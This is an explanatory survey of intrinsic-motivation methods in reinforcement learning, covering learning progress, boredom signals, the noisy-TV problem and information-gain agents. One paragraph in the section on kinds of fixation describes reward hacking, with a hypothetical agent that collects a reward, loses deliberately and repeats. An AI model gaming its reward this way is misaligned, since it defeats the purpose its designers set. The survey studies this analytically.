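# Learning progress and boredom signals as safeguards against fixation in open-ended agents

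## What does it mean for a curious agent to get stuck?

Learning progress and boredom signals are two ways to guide artificial agents that explore on their own. Learning progress is the improvement in an agent's predictions or performance over a recent period. A boredom signal lowers the value of an activity, or ends the activity, once it is no longer productive. Researchers have proposed both as remedies for fixation, in which an agent keeps spending time on something that no longer yields useful learning or results.

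Most work on this subject is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

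The method works well where rewards are frequent but badly where they are rare. The standard hard case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Even under perfect play, its rewards are hundreds of steps apart (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). An agent that presses buttons at random rarely reaches one, so it has almost nothing to learn from. DQN, an early agent that learned many Atari games from the screen alone, scored 0% of the human average on this game, according to OpenAI's blog post on the same work, *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*.

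### Rewards that an agent computes for itself

The usual remedy adds a second reward. The environment or a designer pays the first for progress on the task; the agent computes the second, the intrinsic reward, from its own experience. The total at step t is

rₜ = eₜ + β · iₜ

where e is the task reward, i the intrinsic reward and β a weight that the designer chooses. Until the agent finds its first task reward, e is zero and i alone shapes what it does. Everything then depends on how one defines i.

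The simplest definition uses visit counts. If N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, the bonus is

i = 1 / √N(s, a)

so that the hundredth visit earns a tenth of what the first one did. The square root has a statistical reason, which Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, set out: the agent's uncertainty about what an action leads to shrinks at just this rate, so the bonus tracks its remaining ignorance. In small environments one can even prove a limit on how far such an agent falls short of the best policy. In large ones the count is useless, because the same screen of pixels seldom appears twice and nearly every count is zero.

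Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a pseudo-count. A statistical model gives the current screen a probability ρ before learning from it and a higher probability ρ′ afterwards, and the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ). If one viewing raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1 and the screen counts as new. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. With a bonus based on the pseudo-count, their agent learned to find its way through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

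Another family of rewards uses a world model, the part of an agent that predicts its next observation from its current observation and action. Prediction error is the difference between the predicted and actual observations. It tends to be large in unfamiliar places and to fall with experience, so a reward equal to the error should draw the agent toward what it does not yet know, without any counting.

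Pixels make a poor target for such predictions. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze: no model will forecast the position of every leaf, so the error stays high and the agent goes on watching something of no consequence to it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) makes its predictions in a space of learned features instead. One network receives two successive observations and must work out which action the agent took between them. To do so it needs features φ that register the effects of the agent's actions, and it gains nothing by registering leaves. A second network predicts the features of the next observation s′, and its error is the reward:

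i = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η is a scaling factor. In a maze built on the game Doom, agents started 270 steps from the goal. Those with ICM learned to reach it every time, and those without ICM never did. When the start was 350 steps away, 66% of the runs with ICM succeeded fully, while a version that predicted raw pixels failed in every run.

Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, gives up forecasting altogether. A network f with random, frozen weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns, from the observations the agent collects, to reproduce those numbers. The reward is the second network's error on the new observation:

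i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Random network distillation (RND) gives an agent a bonus based on its error in predicting the outputs of a fixed, random neural network. Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error measures how unfamiliar an input is. On Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for the average human player. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

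RND remains a prominent method, though *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that its reward does not correspond to any visit count and that nobody can predict how fast it will fade. Some doubt also remains about how much these bonuses help in general. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested pseudo-counts, ICM and RND with the same underlying agent and the same 200 million frames. The newer bonuses brought little or no gain over pseudo-counts on Montezuma's Revenge. On five of six hard games, the bonuses did about as well as simply taking occasional random actions. Their version of RND left out some supporting techniques that had mattered in the original, which puts RND at a slight disadvantage in the comparison.

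### Ignorance and chance

All of these rewards treat surprise or novelty as a sign of ignorance. It often is, but a prediction can also fail because the outcome is random. Uncertainty is reducible (epistemic, in the technical literature) when it comes from the agent's ignorance and data can remove it, and irreducible (aleatoric) when no amount of data can. For example, an agent that has watched a million tosses of a fair coin has nothing more to learn about the coin, but it still predicts about half the tosses wrong.

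Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that when an agent is rewarded for prediction error, even a perfect world model leaves an expected reward equal to the entropy, or randomness, of the next observation. The agent will therefore seek out the most random events it can find. The researchers add that an agent with a weak learning algorithm, too small a model or a restricted view of its surroundings has the same problem even in a world with no randomness.

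### The noisy television

The usual example is a television showing static, and "noisy TV" now means any source of observations that stays unpredictable however long an agent watches it. The problem is as old as the method. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, trace it to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, published in 1991. For a long time it was mainly a thought experiment. The *Large-Scale Study* had not found the effect in its games, so it used an environment built to produce it.

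The experimenters used a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a task reward of 1 only when it reached the goal. It never found the goal in any trial with the task reward alone, but typically learned to reach it every time with an added prediction-error bonus. The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched the television to a random channel.

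Learning slowed drastically, whether the world model used ICM-style features or those of a random network. But when Burda and colleagues ran the agents for long enough, some of them learned to collect the task reward consistently. Later accounts tend to omit this. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that such an agent would end up in front of the television "forever". That overstates the experiment's result, which was a large slowdown in a setting where a task reward was still available to draw the agent away.

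An agent can get stuck this way even without a television in its environment. In the RND experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action, a common precaution against memorised play. A comparison agent, which earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, kept moving back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. It finished with 400 points, far fewer than the agent with no bonus.

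ICM's features can filter out things outside the agent's control, but this gives no protection against randomness that the agent sets off itself. When Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the agent's view with constant white noise, the pixel-predicting agent suffered badly, while the ICM agent still achieved a perfect score. ICM's features could leave out the noise because it carried no information about the agent's actions. But if a television changes channel only when the agent presses a button, the change reveals which action the agent took, and ICM's features are designed to register that information.

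The contrast is sometimes weaker. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues tested both kinds of noise in another set of mazes (*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, 2018). The ICM agent's score fell from 23.8 to 7.7 when the noise was always on and to 7.6 when an action triggered it. But the score of an agent with no curiosity bonus also fell, from 27.0 to 11.6 and 9.8 respectively, so much of the drop probably came from the difficulty of learning with a corrupted view. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) divides the cases more finely, with separate tests for obstacles that drift at random, random pixels that appear whatever the agent does, and random pixels that appear only when it chooses to do nothing.

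The RND agent also got trapped when Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested it in a grid world where one action did nothing except fill about half of the agent's view with random values. RND was supposed to escape both televisions because the output of a frozen network contains no randomness to predict, and OpenAI described it as immune. But each new pattern of static is still an input that the second network has not been trained on.

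### Four kinds of fixation

A curious agent can get stuck on noise it cannot learn to predict, and this is the best-studied case. Such noise includes static and coin tosses, but also anything too hard for the particular agent to learn. In the mazes of Savinov and colleagues, agents carried a gadget that marked the walls, and the ICM agent learned to fire it until the ammunition ran out. Savinov and Lillicrap remark that the marks were predictable in principle, but the physics was too hard for the agent. In a version with no task reward, curiosity made the agent explore less. It scored 72 on a measure of ground covered, while an agent with no reward at all scored 191.

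An agent that sets its own goals can also get stuck on an impossible one. The curious agent of Pathak and colleagues came close to this in Super Mario Bros. A pit about 38% of the way through the first level takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent fell in and died, and nothing in its experience indicated that the level continued on the far side. This agent had no explicit goals, and the pit is passable, since human players cross it. But an agent that had chosen the far side as its goal and could not learn the jump could have spent the rest of its training on failed attempts.

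Endless learnable trivia is a subtler trap. An agent memorising an infinitely long telephone directory could learn any entry and keep improving its recall, but it would learn nothing it could use elsewhere. The closest example in these experiments is the ICM agent, which lingered near walls with varied textures after Savinov and colleagues removed its gadget. The textures changed every episode. They guess that small movements change the view most at close range and so keep the prediction error high, which would make this partly a case of noise.

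Finally, an agent can repeat actions that it has mastered or that keep failing. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it began jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such dangerous moments stay rare in the agent's experience and so keep some novelty. The randomly exploring agents in the Doom maze show repeated failure, since they often got stuck against a wall, even though they had no intrinsic reward. Repeated failure differs from pursuing an impossible goal because a different action could succeed, as when an agent pushes against a wall beside an open door.

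Reward hacking, which means collecting a reward in a way that defeats its purpose, is different from all four. Burda and colleagues describe a possible case. If an agent's game rewards keep adding up across restarts, it could collect a reward near the beginning, lose the game deliberately, and repeat this forever. Reward hacking is about how an agent gets its reward, whereas fixation is about what it gains from the time it spends. The agent with the remote control arguably does both. The agent against the wall is fixated but collects no reward, while an agent that keeps finding new ways to cheat is hacking its reward without being stuck.

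### Paying for improvement

Schmidhuber's answer to the noisy-TV problem, also from 1991, was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error rather than for the error itself. The researchers who built ICM and RND knew of this idea but didn't use it, for practical reasons. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Interest has since revived. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025), who consider robust exploration around noise an open problem, again propose rewarding improvement rather than surprise. An agent watching static would then earn no reward on average, because its predictions would never improve, and it would earn more from anything at which it was still improving.

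## How does an agent measure its own learning progress?

Suppose an agent divides its time among three sources of observations. Source A never changes, and the agent predicts it perfectly. Source B is learnable, and the agent's error on it starts at 1.0 and falls by 20% with every block of visits. Source C is a fair coin, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. The best possible forecast is one half, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss.

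| Blocks spent on B | Error on B | Drop in error from one more block | Error on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.102 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0.052 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.042 | 0.250 |
| 14 | 0.044 | 0.009 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.250 |

An agent whose reward is its prediction error starts with B, where its error is highest. After six blocks, B's error is still slightly higher than the coin's, but after seven it is lower, so the agent switches to the coin. It never returns, because B's error stays at 0.210 without further visits and the coin's stays at 0.25. About a fifth of what the agent could have learned about B remains unlearned.

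An agent whose reward is the drop in error gets no reward from A or the coin. It stays with B until almost nothing is left to learn. After 20 blocks, the next block adds a reward of only 0.002. The agent's total reward from B equals the total drop in error, so it can never exceed 1.0, whereas the error-seeking agent's total reward from the coin grows without limit.

In this example, the agent has access to its true error on each source. A real agent observes only individual errors and has to estimate its progress from them, even though its model changes as it learns and situations rarely repeat exactly. Researchers have found several ways to do this.

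### The drop in expected error

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, gave the agent a second predictor alongside its world model. This "confidence module" learns how large the world model's error tends to be in each situation. After every step both networks learn from the new observation, and the reward is the resulting change in the confidence module's estimate for the situation x that the agent has just been in:

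i = C_before(x) − C_after(x)

Here C(x) is the error the module expects. The reward is positive if the module now expects a smaller error than it did a moment ago, and negative if it expects a larger one. With the coin, the estimate settles near 0.25 and the reward fades. Schmidhuber also wanted the agent to learn easy material before hard, which a reward for error tends to discourage. The agent maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards, so it can accept a few unrewarding steps to reach a place where it expects to learn.

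This method stores no history. Schmidhuber's system had four networks: the world model, the confidence module, one that chose actions and one that estimated their long-run value. He tested it in an artificial world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. Its error in predicting the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the agent concentrated on the states where its predictions could still improve.

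The main setting is how fast the networks learn. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) object that comparing performance just before and just after a single experience is sensitive to chance and works only with a slow learner. A model that memorizes each example at once would seem to improve enormously on anything, even random coin tosses, because it could reproduce the last toss perfectly.

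### Regions and windows

An agent can keep a record of its past errors and check whether they are falling. The difficulty is deciding which errors to compare. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) describes a robot in front of a television showing static. If the robot compares its current error with its error a few seconds ago, it can appear to improve by closing its eyes, because darkness, unlike static, is predictable. The paper argues that such a robot would get stuck opening and closing its eyes.

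The same thing can happen with the three sources. When the agent moves from the coin to source A, its error falls from 0.25 to 0, which looks like more progress than any block of visits to B provides. The move back looks like an equal loss, so a reward that counts both gains and losses adds up to zero over the round trip. An agent that counted only gains would collect 0.25 on each round trip without learning anything.

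Their solution, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), compares errors only within similar situations. The robot has to work out for itself which situations are similar:

1. It stores each experience as a list of numbers, made up of its sensor readings, its action and what it observed next. At first all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many experiences (more than 50 in the 2004 version), the robot splits it in two. It picks one sensor or action variable and a cutting value, so that outcomes within each half vary as little as possible.
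3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of squared errors. After a split, both halves inherit the list.
4. The robot works out which region each possible action would take it to, and usually chooses the action whose region has shown the most recent progress. Some of the time, 20% in the 2004 robot, it acts at random.

A region's learning progress is the difference between two averages:

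LP = Ē(t − τ) − Ē(t)

Ē(t) is the mean of roughly the last 25 squared errors in a region, and τ, typically 15, is the distance between the older and newer windows. Time t counts visits to the region, so a region's score stops changing when the robot stops going there, and only random actions can then update it.

The robot must store everything it has experienced. Oudeyer and colleagues estimated that three million experiences of 20 numbers each, about 34 days of activity, would take up roughly 230 megabytes.

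A region large enough to mix an easy activity with a random one brings back the eye-closing problem on a smaller scale, while a very small region has too few errors to average. Short windows react quickly but pick up chance fluctuations, while long ones are steadier but keep an agent on an activity for some time after its progress has stopped.

These choices can determine whether the method works at all. In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a test much like the three-source example. The agent could sample a constant number, either of two noisy numbers with a fixed average, or a number that drifted over time. The drifting number always leaves something to learn, so a sensible agent should eventually sample it most of the time. With a reward modelled on IAC's, only one of twelve combinations of window settings produced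 this behaviour. In most of the others, the agent sampled everything about equally or concentrated on the noisy numbers. This reward used the absolute size of the change in error, which makes it more vulnerable to chance than IAC's original.

### What the robots took up and dropped

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested IAC on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot set the speed of each wheel and the pitch of a sound, then tried to predict its distance from the toy. Sounds in one range of pitches made the toy move at random. Sounds in a second range made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. Sounds in the remaining range left the toy still, and the distance then depended on the robot's own movement in a way that was more complicated but learnable.

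The robot tried everything equally for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump. After about 3,000 actions it switched to the sounds that made the toy stand still, and it rarely made the sounds that set off random movement. At first the robot put the random and the complicated sounds into the same region, where its error was rising. Its progress on the complicated sounds became visible only after occasional random actions had supplied enough examples to split that region.

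While the robot focused on the easy sounds, it learned less about the complicated ones than a robot acting entirely at random. Over the whole experiment, though, IAC learned the complicated sounds about 2.6 times faster than random action and ended with a slightly smaller error.

The playground experiment used a real robot, Sony's dog-shaped AIBO, on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, bite, and bash with a leg, and it could sense whether an object was in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. One toy could be bitten and another could be bashed. The robot started with no information about which toy was which, or about the need to face a toy to get any result.

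In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began with random actions and then spent a period just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, mostly at nothing, and then bashed in all directions. It went back to looking, this time around one of the toys. Then it bit the toy that could be bitten, left it, and came back for a second period of biting. Finally it learned to bash the other toy. The robot returned to both looking and biting after dropping them, each time in a more focused way.

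A run on the real robot took hours, so the researchers built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. In 34% of runs, the robot went through the full sequence, starting with looking and making unfocused attempts at both biting and bashing before succeeding at each. Biting usually came before bashing, which has one more variable to control. Every run included a period of regular successful biting, and 78% included one of successful bashing.

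These results support the idea that a progress signal moves an agent on from what it has mastered, often from easier activities to harder ones. They are weaker evidence that the signal leads an agent through everything it could learn, since in 22% of the runs the robot never settled into successful bashing. The setup was also easy, because the toys returned to rest after every action and the robot only had to consider the progress it could expect from its next move.

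### An old model against a new one

IAC has to average over many errors partly because its older and newer errors come from different experiences. An agent can avoid this by keeping an earlier copy of its world model and testing both copies on the same observations. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, makes this a general requirement:

progress = L(old model, data) − L(new model, data)

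The loss, L, measures how badly a model predicts the data. In Schmidhuber's theory, the data are everything the agent has observed so far. Testing a model on all of the agent's history takes more computation as that history grows, so working systems have used only part of it.

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, use only recent observations to measure learning progress. They explain that the ideal reward would be the improvement on everything the agent will need to predict. But an agent exploring an unknown world cannot know what that includes, and calculating the improvement at every step would take too much computation. Their substitute assumes that improvement on one sample reflects improvement in general, and that recent improvement is a guide to future improvement.

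One option for the old model is the model as it was δ updates ago, but the agent then has to store all the versions in between. Kim and colleagues found it impractical to store more than three with their networks. With so short a gap, the old and new models are often nearly identical. Kim and colleagues tested a gap of one update with an agent that could turn to watch different moving objects in a virtual room. In seven of eight experiments, the agent divided its attention between lifelike and other objects much as an agent turning at random did.

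Their own method, γ-Progress, replaces the stored versions with a single running average:

i = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new)

θ_old ← γ · θ_old + (1 − γ) · θ_new

θ_new stands for the current weights of the world model, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and θ_old for the averaged ones. The agent needs to store only one extra copy, however far back the average reaches. Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.9995 in all their experiments. Each update then moves the old weights 0.05% of the way toward the new ones, and the average looks back over roughly 2,000 updates.

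If γ is too low, the old model follows the new one so closely that the agent may abandon hard material before it has begun to improve. If γ is too high, the agent compares itself with a much older version of itself and overestimates what it can still learn. On source B, for example, the reward would continue after the error reached zero, until the old model caught up. On the coin, both models eventually forecast one half, and the difference between them disappears.

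This method needs no regions, since switching activities changes the test for both models at once. The robot would therefore get no reward for closing its eyes in front of the static, because both models would predict darkness equally well.

### Change in the weights

An agent can also learn without its error falling. In the test with the drifting number, a fast learner would fall behind if it stopped learning, but while it keeps up with the drift, its error stays roughly level and the older and newer windows look alike. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) points out that a network's error can also stay flat for a long time before a sudden improvement, or rise temporarily on the way to a better result. A reward based on error would record no progress in the first case and negative progress in the second.

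One alternative is to look inside the model and measure how much it changes. Schmidhuber had suggested in 1991 that an agent could predict future changes in its world model's weights and use them as the reward. The version that Linke and colleagues tested adds up the absolute changes:

i = ‖w_t − w_{t−1}‖₁

In the simplest learner, w is a single number, the current estimate. Each observation changes w by α · δ, where α is the step size and δ is the error, so the reward equals α · |δ|. To compute this reward, the agent needs only the weights from before and after an update, and it has no windows to set.

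The measure also has some theoretical support. If the learner's belief about an unknown number is a bell curve of fixed variance σ², then

(w_{t+1} − w_t)² / 2σ²

is exactly the Bayesian surprise, a standard measure of how far an observation has shifted a belief. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the expected value of this quantity is the information gain. Large neural networks do not satisfy these conditions, so for them the change in weights is only a rough stand-in.

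How well weight change measures learning progress depends on how the learner handles noise. If its step size is fixed at 0.1, every coin toss shifts its estimate by about 0.05, no matter how many tosses it has seen. If it averages all the tosses instead, the hundredth shifts the estimate by only about 0.005, and later ones by less. In a test by Linke and colleagues, an agent rewarded for weight change preferred the noisy numbers when its step sizes were fixed. When they added Autostep, which reduces the step size when errors keep switching between positive and negative, the agent came to prefer the drifting number. Its average error was 0.108, compared with 0.292 for an agent rewarded for squared error.

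Two other rewards came within 0.002 of that result, so the test does not show that weight change is clearly the best. But it shows that the quality of the learner can matter as much as the reward formula. The window-based reward worked with one combination of settings when step sizes were fixed, but with none when Autostep was running.

The method is harder to use with large networks. Kim and colleagues note that it requires an update after every step, which takes a lot of computation for a deep network. Blad and colleagues add that the size of a change doesn't show whether successive changes point the same way, so weights that only jitter back and forth can still produce a reward. Their gradient-momentum coupling favours changes that persist in one direction.

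### Gains, losses and forgetting

A change in weights has a size but no sign, whereas a change in error can go either way. There are three common ways to turn it into a reward:

- **Signed progress** is the older error minus the newer one, so a decline counts as negative.
- **Clipped progress** is max(0, older error − newer error), so a decline counts as zero.
- **Absolute progress** is |older error − newer error|, so a decline counts as much as an improvement of the same size.

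Suppose the agent reduces its error on source B to 0.05, then trains on something else and finds that the error has risen to 0.40. Signed progress on B is −0.35, clipped progress is 0 and absolute progress is 0.35. Only absolute progress sends the agent back to the skill it is losing.

Schmidhuber's 1991 reward and IAC both use signed progress. Forgetting was less of a danger in IAC because each region had its own predictor, so practising one activity left the predictors for the others unchanged. Oudeyer and colleagues preferred the design for this reason. Most later agents use one network for everything, and training it on new material can overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

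*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) describes an agent in the video game Minecraft whose curriculum chose which items it should practise collecting, based on recent progress in its success rate. When the curriculum responded only to improvement, progress at collecting saplings kept the agent on the surface. It then got better at finding other surface items, so the curriculum chose more of them. Meanwhile, the agent forgot how to find things underground, and the curriculum did not bring those tasks back because it did not respond to falling success rates. As a result, groups of skills rose and fell in cycles.

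A curriculum based on absolute progress, which the paper calls bidirectional, prevented these cycles by returning to underground tasks as soon as success on them began to drop. To detect such drops, an agent has to retest old skills from time to time.

Absolute progress removes the limit on the total reward an agent can get from one source. If the error on B rises from 0.05 to 0.40 and then falls back, signed progress adds up to zero, clipped progress to 0.35 and absolute progress to 0.70, although the agent has ended up where it began. Linke and colleagues warn that absolute values need care because they can reward a model for getting worse. Taking the absolute value also turns random errors in the progress estimate, which would otherwise average out, into a small but steady reward.

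## Why should learning progress ignore noise, and when does it not?

An ideal learner would get no reward from noise, because it can learn nothing from it. Theorists describe this ideal in terms of information gain, which measures how far an observation changes an agent's beliefs about how the world works. Real agents can only estimate their progress, and they can overestimate how much they learn from noise.

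### Information gain

The agent begins with a set of hypotheses about the world and gives each hypothesis ν a probability w(ν). After an observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between its beliefs after and before the observation:

IG = Σ w_after(ν) · log( w_after(ν) / w_before(ν) )

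The sum runs over all the hypotheses. If the agent considers four hypotheses equally likely and an observation rules out three of them, it gains log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If its probabilities stay the same, it gains nothing.

A coin whose bias the agent already knows is an example of the second case. The agent has only one hypothesis about the bias, and its probability is 1 before and after every toss, so the information gain is always zero.

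A coin of unknown bias is different. Suppose the agent at first considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first toss gives it 0.28 bits. As its estimate settles, each further toss changes its beliefs less, and the expected total after n tosses approaches

½ log n + a constant

This is a special case of Clarke and Barron's result, described in *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding*, that the total grows like (d/2) log n when there are d unknown numbers to learn. For the coin, the total is about 2.7 bits after 100 tosses, 6.0 after 10,000 and 9.4 after a million.

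The slope of ½ log n is 1/(2n), so the hundredth toss yields about 0.005 nats (natural-logarithm units, each about 1.44 bits). *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) proves that 1/(2n) is also an upper limit on what such an agent can expect to gain from its next toss, where n includes the weight of its initial beliefs. The limit applies to any sequence of heads and tails, so even a very unusual run cannot keep the expected gain high.

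The total still grows without end, so the agent never finishes learning about the coin. It moves on because the rate falls, and sooner or later something else offers more. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for worlds with a finite number of states, in which an agent acting at random could get from any state to any other. An agent that follows their approximate plan for maximizing information gain never stops retrying every action in every state, so it cannot stay in front of a television permanently, although it will keep coming back.

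They also warn against adding up information gains like ordinary rewards. In a simulation, they drew 1,000 samples from a distribution with three outcomes, starting from beliefs that were somewhat wrong. The sum of the one-step gains rose steadily, but the distance between the current and original beliefs went up and down, because some observations moved the beliefs back toward their starting point. The gains add up properly only as expectations about the future. An agent rewarded for every actual shift in its beliefs is also rewarded for shifts that cancel out.

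### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is knowledge. It seeks observations to which it has assigned a low probability. This works in a deterministic world, where an agent can be surprised only by what it has not yet learned. In a random world, the agent may treat noise as information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", as Orseau explained in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013).

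Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced improbability with information gain. Their agent, KL-KSA, can consider every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. They prove that it does not count noise as information. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

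They also show that the agent avoids traps it could not escape. Orseau pointed out in the interview that an agent whose goal was simply to predict well might jump into a trap where every observation is the same, since its predictions there would be perfect. KL-KSA gives such a move no value because there would be nothing left to learn.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use the same measure in an agent called Inq and explain why its incentive to explore fades. Their proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that the agent's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is finite. For example, an agent choosing among 1,024 equally likely worlds has 10 bits of uncertainty and can expect to gain at most 10 bits, however long it explores. The expected gain from any plan must therefore fall to zero.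 For the coin of unknown bias, the total expected gain has no such limit because the bias can take infinitely many values.

These agents are mathematical ideals that nobody could run in full, but Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested simplified versions on a 10 × 10 grid with a dispenser that paid out at random 75% of the time. In one test, the agents knew everything except the dispenser's location. Once they had found it, its payouts were the only remaining source of randomness. The agents that sought improbable observations stayed beside it, while KL-KSA, which had nothing more to learn, wandered off.

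KL-KSA explored only slightly more than the other agents in that test, but much more when the agents also had to learn the layout of the maze. In one run, it ignored the dispenser's rewards and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440.

### Progress estimated from data

Practical agents usually measure falling errors rather than information gain. The two are related, and Hou and colleagues prove that their version of learning progress is zero exactly when information gain is zero, provided the noise follows a bell curve. But a Bayesian agent can calculate how much it expects to learn somewhere it has never been, whereas an agent that measures its errors needs some experience there first.

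*Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang and colleagues, 2012) connected this approach to an established theory of exploration. It starts from R-MAX, an algorithm for worlds with a finite number of states and actions, which counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a threshold, R-MAX plans as though the action gave the highest possible reward, which encourages the agent to try it. The threshold that guarantees an accurate model is impractically high, at more than a million tries per action in an example with 10 states and five actions. Using one threshold for every action also ignores that noisy actions take more tries to learn than predictable ones.

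Lopes and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate of progress:

ζ̂ = CV(all experiences except the last k) − CV(all experiences)

CV is a cross-validation error. The agent predicts each past outcome using a model trained on all the others, then averages the errors. If the last k experiences have barely improved the model, the agent can treat the action as known.

The agent does not know how much of its error comes from randomness, so it cannot tell from the error alone whether it has finished learning. Learning progress deals with this by taking the difference between two errors, which cancels the part caused by randomness.

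They prove that the expected value of ζ̂ shrinks in proportion to 1/n². The coin example shows roughly why. According to *An Integral Representation of the Logarithmic Function with Applications in Information Theory* (2019), the expected divergence between an estimated fair coin and the true one falls like 1/(2n) after n tosses. Leaving out the last k tosses therefore raises it by about k/(2n²), or roughly 0.0005 nats for the last ten tosses out of 100. These amounts add up to a finite total, so an agent gets less reward for watching a coin when it is rewarded for falling error than when it is rewarded for information gain.

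The agent sees only an estimate of this average, which could be low by chance and end exploration too early. Lopes and colleagues add a safety margin:

ζ = ζ̂ + α√ν

Here ν is the variance of the individual errors and α sets how cautious the agent is. They prove that, with this margin, some threshold makes the method efficient in an unchanging world. With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best policy then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

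But the margin partly undoes the cancellation. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the standard deviation of the individual errors settles near 0.66 nats, so the score ζ settles near 0.66α. A threshold below that value would permanently mark the coin as worth exploring. The threshold therefore has to allow for the noisiest action in the world, and the agent may know nothing about that action in advance.

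The method performed well in three tests on a grid of 25 states, some of them very noisy. When R-MAX and a related Bayesian method had correct information about the noise, the progress-based agents needed only moderately more steps to find the best route. When that information was wrong, the progress-based agents still found the route, but the two count-based methods did not, because they kept exploring states they already knew and neglected noisy ones. In the third test, the experimenters waited 900 steps and then changed what actions did in a state along the best route. The count-based methods could not recover, while the progress-based agents detected their errors and explored again.

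### False progress

Suppose an agent watching pure noise compares the mean of its latest n errors with the mean of the n errors before them. Its errors are independent, with a constant mean and a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two means therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).

Signed progress therefore pays nothing on average, but absolute progress does. The average size of a bell-curve variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the agent's average reward is

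σ√(2/n) · √(2/π) = 2σ / √(πn)

Clipped progress gives half as much. For σ = 1, the average rewards are:

| Errors in each window | Absolute progress | Clipped progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 128 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With 25 errors in each window, an agent using absolute progress earns more than twice as much from the noise as from a nearly noise-free skill whose error falls by 0.1 from one window to the next. To bring the reward for noise below 0.1, it needs about 128 errors per window, and so 256 observations before its first estimate. Shorter windows are enough if the skill keeps improving at a steady rate, because the measured gain then grows with window length. At a rate of 0.004 per observation, the skill earns more than the noise with about 44 errors per window. This advantage disappears as the skill levels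 off.

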